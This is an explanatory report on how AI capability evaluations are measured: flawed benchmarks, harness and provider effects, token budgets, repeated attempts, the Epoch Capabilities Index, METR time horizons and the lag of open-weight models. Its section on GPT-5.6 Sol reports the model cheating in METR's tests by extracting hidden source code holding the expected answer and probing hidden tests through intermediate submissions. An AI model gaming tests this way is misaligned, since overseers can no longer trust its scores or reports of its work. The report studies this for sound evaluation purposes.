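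OpenAI, which sells coding models, conducted both audits and chose which problems to examine and how to classify them. Discrediting a benchmark also removes one way to compare its models with those of competitors. But OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified and had endorsed SWE-bench Pro only five months before, so neither finding was flattering. It also published examples that anyone can check against the public code. The exact number of flaws is much less certain than their existence. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% for SWE-bench Verified, well below the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit, although Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

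### How much the set-up changes a score

A test with perfect questions and grading can still give a misleading score because of how the tester runs the model. Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model.

The company that hosts the model can matter even more, since testers often reach open-weight models through outside providers. Epoch AI tested several models on the same science benchmark, GPQA Diamond, through different providers. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with some of them and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's reading of the charts. Scores fell because some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, while others refused requests when too many arrived.

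Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so a careful evaluation would have less error than the spread suggests. It also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established model. Someone who quickly compares a new open-weight model with a closed one could therefore mistake a hosting fault for a gap in ability.

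Other choices made less difference. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and the randomness setting for one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the model's average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a score in that range has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

The harness doesn't always have a large effect on the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates for the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly distinguishable from chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A harness that wastes tokens might not lower the score without a token limit, but might lower it a great deal under a tight one.

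In its comparison of harnesses, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a limit of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 a limit of 16 million, whichever harness they used. It noted that Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own coding products, might have needed more tokens. A model doesn't always perform best in its developer's product, though. In a task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly used most of them on a script that didn't print the results.

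### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores better by using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's top scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, both published on the same day in September 2026.

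The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model receives everything it needs to solve the game, but it can carry forward only the visible notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, this harness replaces earlier material with a shorter version, a process called compaction, so that the model can build on its previous work.

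Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters, using the example of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its products, so the lower score partly measured how well the model plays without them.

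ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
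| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large at the same setting. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored higher with the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort with the Standard one, and each run cost less.

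ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness as a test of how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The second result is usually more relevant to a capability threshold, because serious users, including attackers, would want those features. Even that result isn't an upper limit on what a model can do with help. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote tools for each game, including maze solvers and programs that predicted how guards would move.

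News coverage often compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had published, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high. The comparison therefore exaggerated the improvement, but the difference in harness doesn't account for all of it.

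### What larger inference budgets reveal

An inference budget is the limit on the tokens, attempts, time or money a model may use on a task. A model that runs out of budget fails the task, even if it was partway to the right answer.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much this matters. Most of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same simple harness. They also reanalysed the institute's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models.

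The models could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks. When the conversation grew too long, the model summarised it and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, although the run ended if it kept giving essentially the same one. The harness returned whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and confirmed only that it had saved the answer in the other half. Each model had five runs per task under each condition.

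| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
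| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains aren't directly comparable because the budgets grew by different amounts. FrontierMath's budget grew tenfold, while TerminalBench's grew by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit. Broken tasks may explain SWE-bench Pro's small gain. The models solved roughly 70% of the tasks McFadyen and colleagues used, and OpenAI says about 30% of the public tasks are broken. If OpenAI is right, extra tokens may not fix many of the remaining failures.

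The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The test included only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each was worth more than eight points and the average gain was about one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues give the gain a margin of error of 11.0 points, almost as large as the gain.

The hacking results have the clearest implications for thresholds. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving with a budget of 50 million tokens. On a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a practice network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. A failure at a smaller budget would be weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

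Newer models generally achieved more with large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Across the benchmarks, newer models could solve harder tasks more reliably, but they didn't always need fewer tokens. If testers keep using the same small budget, they may miss more of each new model's ability and underestimate how fast models are improving.

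These results set a lower bound on what the models can do, because McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods simple and did not tailor the harness to each benchmark. More effort can improve a model's results, but it is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 having an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store, and an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler cost about $20,000. Nobody is likely to repeat tasks like these hundreds of times for a benchmark. With a single task, however, a person can step in when the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, which an automated test would count as a failure.

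### When do repeated attempts help?

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A model that scores 5% could therefore still be likely to solve a task if given 20 attempts. This assumes a 5% chance of success on each attempt at that task, which a benchmark average of 5% doesn't guarantee. The model might always solve one task in 20 and never solve the rest, in which case more attempts wouldn't help.

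The user also has to recognise the correct result. Someone who picks one of the 20 at random has only a 5% chance of getting it. If they use an imperfect check that accepts every correct result and one in ten of the wrong ones, about a third of the results it accepts will be correct.

A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts is far more useful in fields where people can quickly tell which attempt worked. Hackers can often check an attack by running it, but people who ask for help with a biological weapon might need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether a single set of instructions is any good.

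McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models whether their answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit more than one answer raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-bench Pro and had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

Even the gains without feedback may be overstated, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model could have identified the correct one. Scoring only the first or the last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that on some benchmarks, another language model could recover much of the drop in scores by choosing the best answer.

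Whether ten short attempts beat one long attempt with the same total number of tokens depends on the benchmark and the model. Splitting the tokens across ten attempts raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, presumably because they could make good use of a long one.

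### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time. They were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. All three came from the same runs and differed only in how METR scored the model's cheating.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

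| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting attempts where the model cheated as failures can understate its ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

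Whether a model should get credit for cheating on a test depends partly on the threshold. If the threshold is the ability to replace research staff, a model that fakes its results should get no credit. If it is hacking ability, finding and exploiting an unintended weakness is much closer to the skill in question, although a test environment's weaknesses may be nothing like those of a well-defended network.

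METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it rested mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

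### Remedies and their costs

Held-out tasks, which testers keep private, are the most direct defence against contamination. OpenAI now recommends having experts write tasks specifically for testing, citing its own GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers also grade the answers. This work is expensive, and keeping the tasks private makes outside checks harder. The engineers who found the problem with `get_annotation` could do so because they had access to the description, the tests and the original fix. Private tasks also don't stop developers from training on similar ones, though they can expose models that do better on familiar public tests. That familiarity may be one reason why open-weight models appear to lag less on public tests than on private ones.

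People have to read a benchmark's tests to find the defective ones. OpenAI's first audit took at least 828 reviews (six for each of 138 problems) and covered little more than a quarter of one benchmark. AI agents can now do part of the work, as they did in the second audit, but the human reviewers still found more broken tasks. Catching cheating takes a similar effort, since someone has to examine what the model did as well as whether it passed.

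Giving every model the same fixed budget makes comparisons fairer, but a small budget can understate the abilities of the newest models the most. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every model at the same set of budgets, ranging from small to large.

A published harness lets readers see what a score depends on. Epoch AI publishes its prompt, tools, token limits and test environment for SWE-bench Verified. When it upgraded the harness, the environment and the limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and readers could tell that the models had not changed. The new scores were not comparable with the older ones, so Epoch AI had to test key models again, and its default graph leaves out the older results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* instead labels results from both harnesses, so readers can choose the one that suits their question.

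Plotting success against tokens used is the best way to find out whether a low score is due to a small budget. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a minimum. Producing these curves can take an enormous number of tokens. For SWE-bench Pro alone, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens for each of 6,000 runs (ten runs per task for each of six models, on 100 tasks). That is a maximum of 180 billion tokens, although many runs stopped well before the limit.

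Testers can draw part of the curve of score against token budget without new runs. METR did this in its comparison of harnesses by rescoring finished runs, counting each one as a failure until the point where it was complete. This is easy enough to do for almost any benchmark with saved records, but it can't show what would happen beyond the original limit. It may also understate what a model can do with a small budget, because a model told it had fewer tokens might have used them more economically from the start.

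## Can many scores be combined into one measure of progress?

A single benchmark separates models only over a limited range of ability. GPT-2 was clearly better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, and two strong recent models would both score near 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so tracking progress towards a threshold for longer than that requires combining several benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon combine them in different ways.

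### How the ECI places models on one scale

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

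The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its own difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

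Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models connect them. Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. On X, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%. The logistic curve gives 27% when its input is about −1 and 73% when it is about +1, so A is 10 points below X's difficulty and B is 10 points above it. B is therefore 20 points ahead of A. On Y, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, so C is 20 points ahead of B and 40 ahead of A. A is also 30 points below Y's difficulty, so the method predicts that it would score about 5% on Y.

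Nobody knows the slopes beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities and difficulties, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A model needs at least four scores to be included. If it has been tested in several settings, Epoch AI uses its highest score on each benchmark. Using the highest score suits a measure of capability, but it gives models tested in more settings more chances at a lucky result.

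The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change the differences between them, so the predictions would stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope wouldn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130.

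The other models' scores are uncertain. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 has an ECI of 149.9 (interval 146.6 to 152.6) and Grok 4 has 147.4 (interval 144.6 to 150.0). Because these intervals overlap, we can't tell from the index with much confidence which model is more capable. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results fit a difficult benchmark and an extremely difficult one about equally well, and Ho and colleagues suspect their method overestimates the difficulty in such cases.

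### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with people. It has skilled people attempt its tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and uses the times of those who succeed as the measure of a task's length. Where it lacks such timings, it estimates the length. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

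Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is 50%.

This is nearly the same equation as the ECI's. The main difference is that the ECI estimates difficulty from models' scores, while METR measures it by how long tasks take humans and assumes that longer tasks are harder for models too.

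METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, on the older version of its task suite. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 1.39 / 2.37 ≈ 0.585

A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, and the corresponding task length is

t = 289 × e^(−ln 19 / 0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes

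| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The same model could therefore have a horizon of nearly five hours or of two minutes, depending on how reliable it needs to be. A threshold about unsupervised work, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, may depend more on the lower rows of the table than on the headline number.

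Those lower rows are also the least certain. At a true success rate of 95%, 40 attempts produce only two failures on average, and one more or one fewer would change the observed rate to 92.5% or 97.5%. Small errors in the curve's steepness also cause larger errors in the horizons towards its ends. If the 80% horizon were 40 minutes instead of 27, the 95% horizon would be over four minutes, and if it were 18 minutes, the 95% horizon would be under one minute.

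The shape of the curve is an assumption as well. It has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's results on ten-hour tasks affect its predicted success on two-minute ones. The curve also approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, whereas a real model may keep failing a few short tasks because the grading is faulty. The fit can only account for such failures by flattening the curve, which makes the model look less reliable on short tasks than it is. METR calculated the two-minute figure from the fitted curve rather than measuring it directly.

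### Does one ability explain the scores?

Both measures describe a model's ability with a single number, though METR adds the steepness. This works rather well for the ECI. Ho and colleagues accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, using each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. Correlations were similar whether the two benchmarks came from the same field or from different fields. The medians for these two groups were 0.68 and 0.79, but the page is inconsistent about which median belongs to which group.

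Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's results, for example, include GPT-2 XL from 2019, which would score below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any benchmark. A high correlation across six years of models doesn't mean that benchmarks would rank two models released in the same month in the same order.

Some models also depart consistently from the general pattern. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such patterns with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation. The first combination gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant,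 gave higher scores to models that were good at working as agents and bad at vision and mathematics. Its top scorers were all versions of Claude.

Greg Burnham, who wrote that analysis, gives two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but the difference matters for thresholds. Hacking ability would improve along with mathematics and coding in the deep world, while in the contingent world it might lag until a developer trained for it and then jump. Burnham considers the pattern in the Claude models weak evidence for the contingent world.

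*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined a much larger set of models, with scores from 4,395 open-weight models on 19 types of multiple-choice puzzle, such as parsing logical formulas and detecting sarcasm. A conventional factor analysis, which looks for hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together, found one dominant factor. It accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained, and it correlated with the models' parameter counts. Kearns concluded that this apparent general ability was largely a stand-in for model size.

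Kearns's alternative is a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI system's size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect its scores through an S-shaped curve, allowing for some measurement error. Kearns found three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on reasoning steps and common sense, and the third on keeping track of a situation over several steps.

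The claim that size explains the general factor is weaker than it first appears. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left out size, the analysis found almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to make the dominant factor disappear. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between puzzle types only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of the same size still differed in ways that affected most of the puzzles. The thesis is better evidence that the number of abilities an analyst finds depends on how they assume ability relates to scores.

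Kearns then tested how well the methods predict scores on a type of puzzle left out of the analysis, fitting each method to the lowest 80% of scores on that type and using it to predict the top 20%. This resembles judging a new model stronger than its predecessors. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Its advantage over principal components could be due to chance.

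Using more abilities also causes practical problems. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four abilities instead of one and includes groups of people as test-takers. It predicted left-out scores far better than a single index did. Some of that improvement probably comes from including people, who tend to do well on puzzles that are hard for models and badly on science questions that are easy for them. But the data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs also produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that newer models in a family are usually better. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

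Statisticians call this family of methods item response theory. It was developed for educational testing, where thousands of students may answer the same questions, but AI researchers usually have many questions and few models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations by Jiang and colleagues from the same year, which found that this imbalance can make estimates unreliable, as can abilities that don't follow a bell curve. Models from one company also share data and training methods, so ten of them probably provide less information than ten unrelated models would.

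*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) analyzed only 15 models, while the usual recommendation for an equation with both difficulties and slopes is at least 200 test-takers. The calculation did not converge, and the estimated abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, a far wider spread than such scales normally have. The distances between the models were therefore close to meaningless. Their order was still quite secure, because the ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.986.

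The ECI covers many more models than that and uses whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, so it needn't be as unstable. But its scores still depend on which models and benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double that benchmark's influence without adding any new information.

### Are equal steps on the scale equal steps in ability?

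Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Linearity is necessary for claims about how fast AI is improving, but not for ranking models.

The data can't establish that the scale is linear. Suppose someone replaces each capability C with H = e^C and each difficulty D with T = e^D. The ECI equation then becomes

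score = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^α)

The two scales give exactly the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one over the other. Steady progress that adds the same amount each year on the first scale multiplies capability by the same factor each year on the second, where it looks like explosive growth.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions also determine the intervals. A rise in IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. Equal steps on the ECI multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. This is a property of the equation, and it doesn't imply that equal steps make equal differences to what a model can do in the world. Epoch AI accepts that other things people care about may not be linear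 in ECI points.

Ho and colleagues compared their index with METR's time horizon results and found that the horizon in minutes was roughly e^(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is capability on their original scale. This relationship accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

| Model | Capability (original scale) | Time horizon implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
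| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 3 hours |

The two steps on the index are about the same size, 0.56 and 0.49, but the first adds 26 minutes to the time horizon and the second adds two and a half hours. The same models can therefore follow a steady line on the ECI and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. People who call progress steady and people who call it explosive may agree about every test result.

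The two measures agree, but they are also less independent than they used to be, because the ECI now includes METR's time horizons as one of its 59 benchmarks.

The choice of scale affects how to interpret Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which counts two normal years of progress in one year as a doubling. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on their index, which corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by about 7.6. At double that speed, models would gain 1.10 units a year, and the horizon would be multiplied by 7.6 × 7.6, or about 58. Doubling the factor to about 15 would set the threshold much too low, because it corresponds to progress only about a third faster than normal.

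### Do time and money give better units?

A common reply to the scale objection is that some measures have natural units, such as hours or dollars, whose size doesn't depend on which models or benchmarks are included. Someone told that a model can complete four-hour tasks can picture such a task and test the model on one, which isn't possible with a rise of ten ECI points.

This is a real advantage, but the natural unit belongs to the task. It doesn't follow that doubling a task's length always makes it harder by the same amount. Suppose a model had the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. If its 50% horizon were 289 minutes, its 80% horizon would be

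289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 27 minutes. It also comes from a fitted curve, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap suggests that the model fails a fair number of short tasks and completes some very long ones. Factors other than length must account for much of a task's difficulty for the model.

How long a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. In the analysis with four abilities, skilled generalists scored 22% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored about 95%. Most people solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI, which have been hard for many models. The time also depends on the person. A bug that takes the project's maintainer ten minutes might take an equally skilled newcomer a day, so anyone using a measure in hours has to specify whose hours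 they are.

A measure in a natural unit, such as hours, still depends on the choice of tasks and scoring rules. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, all in hours, varied more than twentyfold with how METR treated cheating.

Measuring progress in money has similar strengths and weaknesses. Cost is directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold, which refers to replacing researchers at competitive cost, while the ECI leaves out price and speed. But the cost of running a model is only part of the cost of getting work done. Suppose each attempt costs $10, checking each result costs $30, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $80 on average. If a person would do the job for $100, the model is cheaper. If the model's success rate falls to 30%, each success costs about $133 and the person is cheaper, even though each attempt still costs $10.

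Time and money are therefore better units for connecting a score to a threshold, because people can check them against real work. They help more with interpreting the score than with measuring ability on a scale with equal steps.

### What can a general index say about a narrow ability?

Many thresholds concern one field, and a general index may contain little evidence about that field. Of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, only Cybench and ExploitBench are obviously about hacking, and none is obviously about biological weapons. A model could improve greatly in either field without much effect on its ECI. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field.

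Epoch AI also publishes indices for particular fields. For each index, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160. This model performs on mathematics as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to. Epoch AI had to add 34 hacking benchmarks because the general index had almost none.

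These indices are more relevant to a threshold, but Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. They can therefore show that a model is unusually good at hacking for its time, but not whether hacking ability has improved faster than other abilities. They may also cover only some of the relevant skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly tested whether models could build exploits. An attacker also has to find a vulnerability to exploit, and OpenAI's description of its High level mentions both tasks.

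The general index still provides some information about a narrow ability if the two are correlated. The ECI's median correlation with its own benchmarks is 0.90, and the lowest is 0.46. If a dangerous ability were linearly related to the ECI, knowing a model's ECI would reduce the uncertainty about that ability by 56% at a correlation of 0.90, but by only 11% at 0.46. Both reductions are probably overestimates, because the benchmarks are part of the index, which raises the correlation, and because the models closest to a threshold are usually recent ones, whose scores differ much less than those of all models since 2023.

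A single index also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, which may be wrong for a threshold that requires several skills at once. Suppose a weapons project has three independent stages, and help from a model gives a 90% chance of success at each of the first two and a 10% chance at the third. The average is 63%, but the chance of completing all three is only 8%. A second model that gives a 60% chance at every stage is more dangerous, because it raises the chance of completing the project to 22%, but an index based on averages would rank it lower.

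Developers can adapt the method to their own concerns. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes about the organisation, Anthropic has built an internal version of the ECI with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public version, so outsiders can't use the public ECI to check them.

A large rise in ECI gives outsiders good reason to look more closely at a model. If a model's ECI is much higher than that of a model already known to have a dangerous ability, it probably deserves the same precautions until someone tests it. But no known ECI score marks a capability threshold. Finding one would require models that experts had independently judged to be above and below the threshold, and the score would be reliable only for models with a similar mix of strengths.

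## How far are publicly testable models behind the most capable ones?

At the end of June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was available to paying users but not for download. Only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had been using internally since February. Outsiders trying to measure what AI could do therefore had to test the weaker models.

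The example shows two of the three gaps between the models outsiders can test and the most capable ones. Open-weight models trail closed ones, and released models trail unreleased ones. The third gap is between a released model with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests and the same model without those safeguards. Researchers have measured the first gap many times, but most of what outsiders know about the other two comes from individual cases.

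### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its capabilities index (the ECI). On average, the open-weight model lagged by four months. Epoch AI measured each day's lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

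The result depends a lot on what counts as significantly better. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the model instead needed the higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). But the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model could plausibly be as capable as Gemini 3 Pro. A near miss like this can count as catching up under the lenient rule but not under the strict one.

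The four-month figure is probably an underestimate. The average gap over the period was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking ability. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 also matched the same closed models when the limit was 50 million.

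On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the real lag may be a little shorter.

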